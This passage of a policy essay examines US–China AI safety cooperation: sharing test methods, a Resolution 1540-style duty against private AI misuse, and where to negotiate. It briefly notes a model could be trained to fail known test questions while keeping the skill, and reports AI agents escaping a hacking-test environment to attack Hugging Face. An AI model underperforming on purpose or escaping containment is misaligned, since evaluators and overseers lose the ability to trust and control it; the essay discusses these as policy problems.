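None of this would satisfy a Chinese official whose real complaint is about chips. MacCarthy and Schonander would say that chips should be negotiated separately, which is easier for the United States to accept because it controls the chips. But they also say that Washington must not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, which gives Beijing something in return. Trump has offered a small concession on chips outside such talks. CNA reports that he suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China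 in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would also leave the gap between the two countries in place, but it might make equal procedures look less like a substitute for fair treatment.

### What a good test teaches a rival

A test of hacking skill consists of a practice network, a target and a way of scoring each attempt. A developer can use the same set-up to train a model to hack by rewarding it whenever it gets in, so a government that shares the test also shares some training material. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents show more concern than Chinese ones about accidentally improving an adversary's cyber capabilities, and they point to an executive order that restricts American investment in certain technologies abroad.

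Sharing tests can also help a rival hide what its models can do. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill, so the model looks harmless to anyone who uses that test.

The usual answer, and I think the right one, is to share a test's design but keep its contents secret. In the biology example, each government would learn about the two groups and the blind marking but write its own laboratory problem, so a rival couldn't train a model on the questions. Hiding is also less of a worry when governments don't exchange scores, since neither relies on the other's results. It becomes a worry again when American testers use the shared method on a Chinese open-weight model, and for that they would need private questions.

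This separation is harder for cyber tests, because much of their value lies in the practice network. The historical precedents don't settle the matter. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection techniques, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Siddiqui and colleagues mention cooperation to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. Improving the lock on a warhead does not increase its explosive power, but a better hacking test can be used to produce a more capable hacker. It would make sense to start with reliability and biology and leave practice networks until much later.

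A rival may also know most of the methods already. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a white paper from Tencent refers to the evaluations that American developers run. This makes the exchange less dangerous but also less valuable, since experts don't need to meet to share published documents. They could add what rarely gets published, such as why they abandoned a test or which designs gave misleading results. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts did something similar with their memos on how AI fails.

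### Nobody can see a method in use

A government can share an excellent test protocol and never use it, or use it on a weakened version of a model and release the stronger one. Scher and Thiergart write that, to trust a test someone else ran, a government would need to know that the testers examined the right model, that the process protected both sides' secrets, and that the test measured what it was supposed to measure.

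They think technology could help with the first two. A sealed area inside a chip, known as a trusted execution environment, could run only code that both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's data. But they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and that the science of evaluation is still immature. Where the technology is missing, they would often rely on physical access, which China is least likely to grant.

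Weaker evidence is available without access. For open-weight models, the other side can run the shared test itself. The two governments could also both test the same obsolete open-weight model and compare their scores. This would show whether both can carry out the method competently, and would reveal only that model's capabilities and something about the testers' skill. Conversation also helps, because people who have run a test know which parts of it go wrong, while someone who has only read the protocol will struggle with detailed questions.

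This evidence doesn't cover unreleased models, where a government has the most freedom to skip its own tests. For some methods, though, it hardly matters whether the country sharing them uses them. If Chinese experts described a better way to seal a practice network, American laboratories could adopt it and would be safer even if no Chinese laboratory did the same. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during a test of hacking skills, so a better seal would have helped more than any test score. MacCarthy and Schonander's list already includes techniques for keeping models inside safe environments, and containment would be a good subject for the first meeting.

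## Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals: Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model

A shared test could show that a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, but it would not oblige any government to keep that help from amateurs. Governments already have a similar duty for the weapons themselves. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists, smugglers and other private actors. China voted for the resolution and has hosted training courses on it, so it is a natural precedent for a measure against misuse of AI by private actors.

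### What the resolution requires

The Security Council adopted *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all members when it finds a threat to international peace. The resolution's opening paragraphs contain the main duties.

- Paragraph 1, on support. No state may give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or the means of delivering them.
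- Paragraph 2, on criminal law. Every state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against the same activities. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and people who help or pay for them.
- Paragraph 3, on domestic controls. Every state must account for and physically protect related materials, police its borders, and control exports, including the financing and transport of shipments.
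- Paragraph 4, on follow-up. A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors the work, and the Council "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months.

The later paragraphs use softer language, inviting richer states to help poorer ones write the laws and calling for cooperation against trafficking. Paragraph 5 preserves existing rights and duties under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

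A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when carrying out activities it covers. This definition includes far more than terrorists. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the London research institute Chatham House, point out that it includes an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without its government's permission. They add that the controls in paragraph 3 apply to everyone who handles the materials, including state bodies.

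The definition is least clear when private and official business mix. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose smuggling network came to light shortly before the vote, sold nuclear technology to several governments. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, treats the network as a clear example of a private actor that worked for money. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, doubts that the resolution could have applied to it, because the network had blurred its links to the Pakistani state so that officials could deny involvement.

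### How China changed the text

President George W. Bush called for the resolution at the UN in September 2003, and the United States then negotiated it with Britain, China, France and Russia, the other four permanent members of the Security Council. Persuading them took about three months, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*. Persuading the Council's other ten members took another month.

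China's main objection was to the word "interdict." The American drafts of December 2003 asked states to cooperate to prevent suspicious shipments "and if necessary interdict" them, meaning stop and seize them in transit. A few months earlier, Washington had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that had agreed to intercept such cargoes at sea, in the air and on land. Beijing was wary of the group, and a Council resolution mentioning interdiction might have given its members legal cover.

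Datan found that the word was still in the draft in February 2004 and that by 24 March the drafters had replaced it with a call for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and did so only after the word was removed. Its ambassador, Wang Guangya, confirmed in the open debate on 22 April that the drafters had deleted the reference at China's request (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004).

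Wang also said that the draft reflected other Chinese proposals, but he did not list them. In his speech, he emphasized a larger role for the UN, decisions that took account of all UN members, and developing countries' right to use dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military applications) for peaceful ends. The final preamble has a sentence protecting peaceful cooperation, but other delegations wanted that too, so interdiction is the only change that can be firmly credited to China from the record.

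The deletion did not settle the argument, because each government voted for the sentence with its own interpretation of it. In the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the record of the vote, the American delegate, James Cunningham, urged all countries to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" trafficking and invited them to join the initiative that China distrusted. Later in the meeting, Wang said that states must pursue the resolution's goals by peaceful means and in strict compliance with international law.

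Datan reports that the United States at first resisted any follow-up body and accepted the committee in its final form only two weeks before the vote, so it would be wrong to conclude that China wanted a weak resolution and the United States a strong one.

### The record since 2004

By the spring of 2005 the committee had received 112 national reports. Many were late, but China's arrived on time, with the Government of China's *Letter dated 4 October 2004 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2004) as its covering letter. Of the UN's 193 members, 185 have since reported, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. An official point of contact has been named by 157 states.

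The Council created the committee for two years at most but has kept renewing its mandate, most recently in November 2022, when it extended the mandate to 30 November 2032. Such steady support from the five permanent members, which disagree on much else, is unusual for a temporary body.

But the laws these reports describe vary a good deal. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that six of eleven countries in Southeast Asia, a region with many busy ports, had national export control legislation by March 2026. Liberia last sent a report in 2013. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes a 2020 survey that reached 105 national points of contact and got 34 replies. It found that many of the officials were unsure what their role was.

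The Stimson Center traces part of the weakness to the design. The Council never defined "appropriate" or "effective", so each state decides what they mean. The committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government that has not asked for help, and they cannot tell a state which of its gaps is most dangerous. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider producing a voluntary technical guide. The first, on export controls, was not finished until late 2025.

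Political disagreements have slowed the work further. In March 2026 the committee had no chair, and three of its nine expert posts were empty. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia insists that the committee control them strictly. The committee approves the experts' proposals only if no member objects. A British diplomat told UNODA that an earlier annual work programme had gone through six drafts without agreement.

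None of this shows whether the resolution has stopped an attack. Terrorists have not used a nuclear weapon since 2004, but they had not used one before then either. The safest claim is that many countries now have laws against this kind of trafficking that they lacked before, and that the resolution gave those countries a reason and some help to write the laws.

### Why it suits Beijing, and why to start there

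The resolution passes the four tests that a proposal faces in Beijing fairly easily. It targets private actors, so it treats no government as a suspect. It came from the UN, and the 2025 white paper calls for the UN to be at the centre of rules for new technologies. Each state acts on its own territory through its own legal procedures. The text also leaves so much to national judgment that it resembles the white paper's language on "national conditions".

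Resolution 1540 also asks states about their laws rather than their capabilities. A report to the committee can list criminal statutes, licensing rules and customs powers without disclosing the number of warheads or the quality of a laboratory. China's reports cover legislation, law enforcement and international cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024). The same page lists a seminar in Beijing in 2006, the committee's first country visit to China in 2014, and four training courses for officials from the region between 2015 and 2024. These activities suggest that China actively supports the resolution.

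China also has a self-interested reason to like the arrangement. As a permanent member of the Council, it sits on the committee for as long as the committee exists. France told the Council in 2004 that the committee would adopt all its decisions unanimously, so China can block any finding, including one about itself. The same is true of the United States.

Starting with private misuse makes sense for AI because neither government gains from it. A pathogen can spread across borders, and a criminal who uses AI to shut down hospitals for ransom may attack either country. Each government can therefore take precautions without worrying that they will give its rival an advantage. Unlike limits on weapons, these precautions are useful even if the other side does nothing.

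The argument for starting with private misuse of AI is weaker if it relies on this step building trust for harder ones, as people who favour easy first steps often hope. China and the United States had sat together on the 1540 Committee for nineteen years when Beijing gave no real answer to the American proposal for missile launch notices. Cooperation against terrorists evidently did not extend to the two governments' own forces. A measure on private misuse of AI therefore has to be worth having for its own sake.

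### An AI version in outline

Resolution 1540 already covers part of the danger. It requires states to outlaw the development of biological weapons by private actors, and assistance to them, whether the instructions come from a textbook or a chatbot. But it does not require AI companies to stop their products from helping someone build such a weapon, and it does not cover cyberattacks. An AI version might read as follows.

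1. No state supports non-state actors that try to use AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to disable critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.
2. Every state makes such use a crime, along with attempts and with knowingly supplying an AI system for it.
3. Every state requires companies that develop highly capable AI systems to test them for these dangers before release, protect unpublished models from theft, and act on signs that a customer is preparing an attack.
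4. Every state requires firms that sell the physical means, such as DNA made to order, to check their customers and the orders.
5. Each state reports its laws to a committee within a year. The reports contain no test scores, computing figures or names of unreleased models.
6. States that can help others write and enforce such laws do so. Nothing in the text restricts peaceful uses of AI or authorises a state to act on another's territory or networks.

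The last sentence serves the same purpose as China's removal of "interdict" from the draft of Resolution 1540 in 2004. An AI equivalent of seizing a ship would be breaking into a foreign data centre to shut down a dangerous model, or stopping a cargo of chips at sea. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for the sentence if it were missing.

Export controls would cause more trouble. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have them, and China could accept that for centrifuge parts. But if the new text treated advanced chips as dangerous material, China would be voting for the principle behind the American chip restrictions it is trying to escape. The outline therefore has no export clause. American officials might object that this leaves a gap, since a terrorist could rent computing power abroad. But they use chip controls mainly to slow a rival state, and a resolution about terrorists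 is the wrong place to defend that policy.

### What states would have to control

Nuclear material is scarce, physical and hard to make, so a government can count it and lock it up. Private citizens also have no lawful reason to keep a nuclear weapon. But AI can be copied for almost nothing, and hundreds of millions of people use it legally. The law therefore has to forbid certain uses rather than possession, and the controls have to apply to something more specific than "AI".

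| Possible object of control | What a state could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished model weights (the trained parameters) | The company guards the file and records who opens it | A thief needs one copy, and the owner still has the original, so may not notice |
| Services that run a model for customers | The provider checks customers and watches for misuse | An attacker can split a plan into harmless-looking questions |
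| Computing power | Data centres check large customers | Using a finished model takes far less computing than training one |
| Biological design tools (programs that propose new proteins or DNA) | Developers limit access to the riskiest functions | The programs are often small, academic and already public |

Although computing power looks like the best candidate for control because chips are physical objects, controlling it would mostly affect the companies and governments that train large models, not terrorists. It would also mean asking China again for the figures it least wants to give.

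Governments might be able to use Resolution 1540 to control some AI tools without a new resolution. The Council defined "related materials" to include technology that appears on national control lists and could help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government could put a biological design tool on its own list and argue that the resolution requires it to control that tool. Ahlström notes that the Council did not specify which national list counts. If one country's list could bind the others, Washington could decide what Beijing must control, which China would not accept. If each list binds only the country that wrote it, this approach adds little to what governments can already do.

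Suppose a man in country C wants to produce a toxin. He asks an American company's chatbot innocent-sounding questions, downloads a Chinese open-weight model to his own computer for the questions the chatbot refuses to answer, and uses a design program published by a university in country D. He then orders DNA from a firm in country E.

Under the outline, the United States must make its company look for warning signs, but the company sees only the innocent half of the conversation. China could have required tests before the model came out, but once the weights are public, nobody there can watch this user or cut him off. Country D can do little about a program that thousands of biologists already have. Country C has a law against what he is doing but no reason to suspect him. The firm in country E has the best chance, because it receives an order for something physical from a named customer.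 But checking orders against a list of known dangerous sequences could miss a new design.

All five states could follow every rule and still fail to stop him, but the rules would create more chances to catch him. The most useful rule is the duty on DNA sellers, which does not regulate AI. It would also be the least contentious rule for Washington and Beijing to negotiate.

### Published weights

Open-weight models are the hardest part of the outline for China, whose developers publish almost all their models. Resolution 1540 forbids states from letting private groups acquire dangerous items, and any such group can download a published model. An AI version, read strictly, would ban publishing any model that gives real help with weapons. Beijing would almost certainly refuse, and the American companies that publish weights would fight a ban at home.

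The opposite choice is to exempt whatever is public, as export controls on technology commonly do. A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted public ones. Four months later, the department announced it was withdrawing the whole rule. Exempting public weights would leave the rules applying only to companies that keep their weights private, even though those companies can still cut off a bad customer and companies that publish their weights can't.

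Paragraph 3 of the outline offers a workable compromise in which each government decides whether to allow publication of a model's weights but must require a test first, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Each state would set its own standard, so a permissive state could approve almost anything. But outsiders can test a published model themselves, so they would soon notice a careless approval.

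### Who judges

The nuclear and chemical treaties each have an international agency with technical staff, and Resolution 1540 could rely on those agencies. The biological treaty has no such agency, which makes the work much harder. AI has none either, so a committee of diplomats that received a report on, for example, China's rules for testing models would have nobody to tell it whether the tests were any good.

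An AI committee that copied the 1540 Committee exactly would check only whether each state has submitted a report and whether the report covers every paragraph of the resolution. It would also help states that ask. Beijing and Washington could both readily accept this, since neither wants foreign diplomats evaluating its companies.

As a modest improvement, the experts could publish model laws and compare national rules side by side without ranking them. The Stimson Center finds that sharing model laws and good practice has helped governments reach a common understanding of Resolution 1540's vague terms. Independent laboratories could continue to test whatever is public and publish their findings, which would embarrass a government without any other government having to accuse it.

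### Does anyone want this?

Officials and scholars who work on Resolution 1540 often discuss AI, but mainly as a complication for the existing rules. UNODA describes a symposium at the University of Warwick on 29 June 2026 on how AI, autonomous systems and transfers of know-how are changing the risks. Japan and the Philippines held a forum in Manila in March where the challenge of semiconductors, AI and biotechnology was a central theme, but it dealt with better export controls and produced no call for a new resolution. UNODA also wants to use AI to help apply the rules, and is seeking funds to build a tool that would help customs and licensing officials recognise controlled goods.

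The closest thing to a proposal for extending the model concerns cyberspace. The Stimson Center's case study draws lessons from Resolution 1540 for holding states accountable for their conduct online, where governments have agreed on broad norms but not on what a state must do to show that it follows them. It suggests borrowing the resolution's methods, such as a checklist of duties and help with writing laws, but does not propose that the Council legislate on AI.

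No government appears as a sponsor of an AI version of Resolution 1540 in UNODA's or Security Council Report's account. The subject has some official support, though, since Bessent has named the spread of weapons skills to non-state actors as a possible topic for the US–China talks. A comprehensive review of the resolution, due by December 2027, would be a convenient place for a state to ask for a statement that the existing duties apply when the help comes from an AI system. Such a statement would need no new law.

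### Objections from 2004 that would return

Many governments disliked how the Council made the resolution, even when they supported its aim. The Council's fifteen members had written general rules for all 191 UN member states, which states usually do by treaty. India asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" (quoted in Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst). Pakistan said after voting in favour that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

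Ahlström finds nothing in the Charter that clearly forbids such a resolution. The Charter does not say that a threat to peace must be a specific event, and the Council has wide discretion in deciding what counts as one. He also says the best sign of whether states accept a resolution of doubtful legality is whether they carry it out. By that measure, the 185 reports are fairly good evidence of acceptance, though a report takes little effort to send.

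The objection is stronger for AI. The Council had called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace as early as 1992, and treaties already governed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council could build on that for the biological half of the outline, but no comparable treaty covers AI-enabled cyberattacks. China told the Council in 2004 that non-proliferation rules should rest on universal participation, so it might prefer to send the cyberattack half to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote but resolutions are not binding.

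Developing countries would also suspect that an AI version of Resolution 1540 was meant to keep technology from them. In 2004 Pakistan objected to lists drawn up by closed groups of supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Philippine ambassador said his country had nothing to proliferate but faced the same duties as countries that did. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that El Salvador, Indonesia, Pakistan, Peru and South Africa complained in 2007 that reporting is hard for small states.

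The outline partly addresses this worry by leaving out export controls and reserving the heavier duties for countries with AI developers or DNA sellers. Other countries would need only a criminal law and an official to answer inquiries. But they could lose access even without an export ban. A cautious company might decide that checking customers in Nairobi is too much trouble and stop serving Kenya. Help with legislation would not prevent that, so the text might also need a promise that states will not treat a customer's nationality as a sign of danger.

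The third objection is about states that back private actors. In April 2004, according to a UN press summary, one delegation complained that the draft dealt only with non-state actors and ignored proliferation by states. The same problem would come up quickly with AI. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking on behalf of Chinese state agencies. Beijing routinely denies such charges. If those employees used AI in an intrusion, Washington would call it support for non-state actors under paragraph 1, and Beijing would say there was no evidence. A committee working by consensus could not settle the dispute.

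A rule about private biological weapons is less likely to run into an accusation of this kind, because neither government is known to use private contractors to spread disease. This is a good reason to negotiate the biological half alone and drop the clause on infrastructure if it stalls the rest. However, the agreement would then leave out hacking, which criminals use AI for far more often than making germs.

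The final objection is that states would comply only on paper. A government can pass a law, send in the text and never prosecute anyone. The record of Resolution 1540 partly supports this objection, but formal compliance can still be useful. The Stimson Center finds that writing a report makes ministries of trade, health and foreign affairs talk to each other. When Costa Rica held its second workshop on an action plan in April 2026, more than forty people from nearly twenty ministries and institutions took part. Police also cannot arrest someone for preparing an attack if preparing it is legal. And because so few countries have companies at the frontier of AI, serious enforcement in two of those countries would matter more than perfect reports from a hundred others.

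### What it leaves untouched

A measure modelled on Resolution 1540 would not constrain what the American and Chinese governments do with AI. In 2004, Germany, Chile and others similarly objected that the resolution neglected disarmament. They won two mentions of disarmament in the preamble but no duty to disarm. China has since expanded its nuclear arsenal without breaching any duty under the resolution, while the United States has kept its far larger one.

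The AI version would likewise not limit what governments themselves do with AI. A military laboratory could train a model to design pathogens or attack power grids, and the outline would require only that nobody steal it. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons that a pathogen model might help create, but it has no inspectors. An intelligence service could use AI to break into the other country's networks even after its own government had reported a full set of laws against hackers. These laws also would not help if AI made war between the two countries more likely, through faster decisions or a false alarm.

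A resolution modeled on 1540 would also only partly cover accidents. The company whose agents broke into Hugging Face had no criminal purpose, so a law against supplying AI for attacks would not have applied. The outline could cover such cases by adding a duty to contain a model during tests, alongside the duty to protect it from theft. Both governments could accept that addition for their companies, but they would be much less likely to accept it for their armed forces, whose tests the committee would never hear about.

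## Bilateral or multilateral: where AI measures are negotiated

Resolution 1540 suited China partly because it came from the Security Council. A poor choice of forum can block an AI agreement even when Washington and Beijing would both accept its content. China says that AI rules belong at the United Nations, while the Trump administration opposes global rules on AI. Moving a proposal from bilateral talks to the UN can therefore resolve a Chinese objection but lead the United States to object.

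### What China has put on the table

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is a statement of Chinese policy with no members, staff or budget. It supports talks "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has reason to pick the friendlier Chinese statements. The initiative also calls for tests matched to the level of risk and for AI that people can review and trace. It does not say that foreigners should do the reviewing, so a government can endorse the whole document without disclosing anything.

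Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's stated purposes are to make AI available to all, create fair conditions for developing it, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address the risks together. It is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, coordinate strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source development.

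A Council of all the members makes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Companies and individuals may contribute money as well as governments, provided the Council approves. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so it excludes the subjects of the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding.

Magliveras mentions no duty to disclose. The closest commitment is the promise to share best practices and coordinate strategies, which are matters of policy. A member could apparently attend every session without disclosing its models' capabilities. This closely fits the Chinese doctrine on transparency, as one would expect of an organisation that China proposed.

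WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to the business news outlet Yicai. The original signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). No G7 or European Union member was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) adds that India, Japan and South Korea also stayed out.

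The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, before any other signatory. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, and the Russian news site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement itself took effect the same day. That would require a third ratification, and it is unclear which country provided it, if any did.

### Why Beijing prefers a large forum

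China's official case is about representation. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily argues that AI governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries have far too little say in it. Xi presented the new organisation as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The complaint has substance, because most countries have no frontier AI company and will be affected by decisions made in California and Hangzhou.

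A large forum also lets Beijing raise its dispute over technology among countries with similar interests. At the Shanghai conference, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times reads as a rebuke of American policy. Many of the other delegations there would also like cheaper access to advanced technology, whereas China is alone in complaining about chip restrictions when it meets American officials.

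A less flattering interpretation is that China likes large forums because it faces less scrutiny there and can win votes. In a bilateral meeting, an American engineer can ask a Chinese one how a particular model behaves. In a council of 38 countries, most delegations have no laboratory of their own and are more interested in getting AI than in inspecting it, and few would want to embarrass the host.

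The voting rules give this reading some support. If all 38 countries ratify, a session needs 26 of them present, and 18 votes could carry a decision if only 26 attend. The decision would not bind the United States. But Magliveras suggests that any rules the organisation produced could feed into the UN's deliberations on AI, where China could present them as the settled view of several dozen states.

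Hárs sees the organisation as part of a pattern in which China works through existing bodies where it can gain enough influence, such as the World Health Organization. Where Western governments keep control, as in the International Monetary Fund, it founds parallel institutions such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. No international body regulated AI, and Hárs thinks a universal one was unlikely to appear soon, so China founded one it could shape. This casts a little doubt on China's stated commitment to the UN. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*, Chinese officials say the body is a "useful supplement" to the UN's role as the "main channel", and that each member could develop AI according to its own circumstances. The latter wording is close to the "national conditions" of the 2025 white paper.

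The first summit, in Beijing in November, seems to have gone as a sceptic would predict. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a deadly attack on a school. The article mainly covers what Iran said, so other delegations may have focused on safety.

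Still, the organisation has so far been a poor way to collect votes. Only ten of Africa's 55 countries were among the original signatories, and Thailand, which has warm relations with Beijing, was not. The scrutiny argument also does not explain why China agreed to talk to Washington alone. A fairer test will come when a member complains about a Chinese product. For example, a Kenyan hospital might find that a Chinese open-weight model it uses invents drug doses. If the Secretariat passed that finding to the other 37 members, the large forum would have produced more scrutiny of Chinese models than any bilateral meeting has.

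### What the UN does now

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and one by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted in March, called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI in support of development. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, was about helping poorer countries build their AI capacity.

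This is the best evidence that the two governments can agree on AI at the UN, but the subjects were easy. Neither text was binding, covered military AI, or required a government to disclose anything about its systems. The American sponsor was the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has taken a different view.

The UN has since set up two bodies on AI, whose terms of reference are in General Assembly Resolution 79/325 of August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, including Americans and Chinese, who serve in a personal capacity. It published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, held its first session the same month. Magliveras notes that neither body can make binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

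Both bodies deal with civilian AI. The General Assembly agreed to hold separate informal exchanges on military AI during 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The panel cannot demand test results from companies or governments, and it publishes its conclusions, so it gives Washington and Beijing no information that others lack. But it can make a finding easier for either government to repeat. If the panel reports that AI agents have begun to escape from test environments, a Chinese official can repeat the finding without appearing to accept an American accusation, and the reverse is true if the panel criticises open-weight models.

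Using the panel this way depends on both governments treating it as neutral. The United States voted against the panel's membership when the General Assembly approved it in February 2026.

### The American objection

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the same visit Xi, whose government prefers to work through the UN, asked for bilateral coordination on AI security risks. The Chinese summary also records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", which suggests that he objects to rules imposed from outside but not to talks with China.

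Shortly before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the South China Morning Post, says observers see the organisation as a competitor to Pax Silica, Trump's initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. Officials in Washington who share that view would treat any measure negotiated through WAICO as a gain for a rival institution, even if they liked the measure. An American signature would also give the organisation the standing it lacks without Western members.

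A more principled version of the objection is that American companies build most of the strongest models, so global rules would fall mainly on them, while most of the governments voting for the rules would have nothing to give up. China would be in a similar position if a bloc made the rules, since it would have to obey rules that others wrote, and so each government objects to negotiating where it expects to be outvoted.

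Neither objection is fixed. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the Council described as open to countries worldwide, according to DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024). The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in 2023, although the host and most of the guests were American allies. China accepted a bilateral dialogue and an incident channel with Washington in 2026.

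China's record looks more consistent if one separates general rules from services that two governments perform for each other. A hotline or an exchange of launch notices sets no rules for other countries, and China has agreed to several such measures bilaterally. China's complaint about blocs and Trump's complaint both concern rules meant to apply to everyone. Neither complaint applies to the incident channel, and neither would apply to an exchange of test methods. They do apply to a measure against private misuse, because it needs the participation of the countries where terrorists live and buy their supplies.

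### Designs in between

Several arrangements fall between a private bilateral deal and a UN negotiation. They differ mainly in who writes the text and who sees what.

| Design | Who writes the text | What Washington and Beijing see | What other governments see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national statements | Each government, after comparing drafts | The other's draft and public promise | Both promises |
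| Bilateral text opened to others | The United States and China | The drafts, and any notices sent to them | The final text, and notices that concern them |
| Talks among the five permanent members | All five | Whatever the delegations say in the room | A joint statement, if there is one |
| Joint glossary | Experts from each participating country | How the other side's experts reason | The definitions |

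The United States and China could make parallel statements. The nearest example is the sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons from the 2024 Lima meeting, which each government published in its own summary. For AI, both could announce on the same day that their companies may test hacking agents only on networks with no internet connection. Trump could present this as an American policy that no foreign body had imposed, and Beijing could present it as a voluntary pledge, in line with its doctrine that transparency should be voluntary.

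Parallel statements can achieve a good deal without a treaty. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar pledge in October, and both countries withdrew thousands. But neither told the other how many it had started with, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished. A promise about sealed test networks would be even harder to check, because satellites cannot see network connections.

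In September 2026 the two texts differed even on the name of the technology. If officials want matching statements, they also have to agree on the English and Chinese wording before either government publishes.

**A bilateral text opened to others.** In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of what became the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries negotiated changes, and most of them eventually joined. China denounced the treaty as a superpower arrangement and did not join until 1992. China would help write a bilateral AI text, so resentment would more likely come from India or Brazil. An American official might also worry that a text open to all countries amounts to a global rule, so the invitation would have to make clear that joining is optional.

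The incident channel is a good candidate for a multilateral agreement, because an escaped AI agent can end up in any country. The difficulty is deciding who receives the notices. If Singapore, Kenya and France joined and every notice went to every member, a notice about a break-in at a Guangdong power company would soon be public, and senders would write as little as possible. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, adopted five months after Chernobyl, has a better rule, which requires a country to notify the states that the accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, a Kenyan victim would get its own notice, and neither Beijing nor Washington would see it unless it was the sender.

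The Security Council's five permanent members, who are also the five recognised nuclear powers, have met as a group on nuclear matters since 2009. The format suits China unusually well because China has equal status under the UN Charter, Russia is also a member, and no one can easily call the group an American bloc. The group is also small enough that others notice when a delegation avoids a question.

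The obvious first subject is the Lima sentence, which Sun Chenghao wants the other three to adopt. Discussing how AI could cause a false missile warning would be more useful, but harder here than between two countries. The Russians would hear anything an American expert told the Chinese about weak points in warning software. China might also have to answer questions from three Western allies at once.

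In the meantime, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin pledged in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risk but reached no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes. The dialogue would leave out Britain and France, which might make agreement easier but would also remove the two governments most likely to ask for the broader wording of their 2022 promise.

The United States and China could write an official AI glossary, as the five nuclear-weapon states did for nuclear terms. They could then take it to the other three states or to the UN's Global Dialogue. Unlike a treaty, a glossary would contain no rules for Washington to object to. Its drafters could start from the 2024 list of AI terms by Brookings and Tsinghua.

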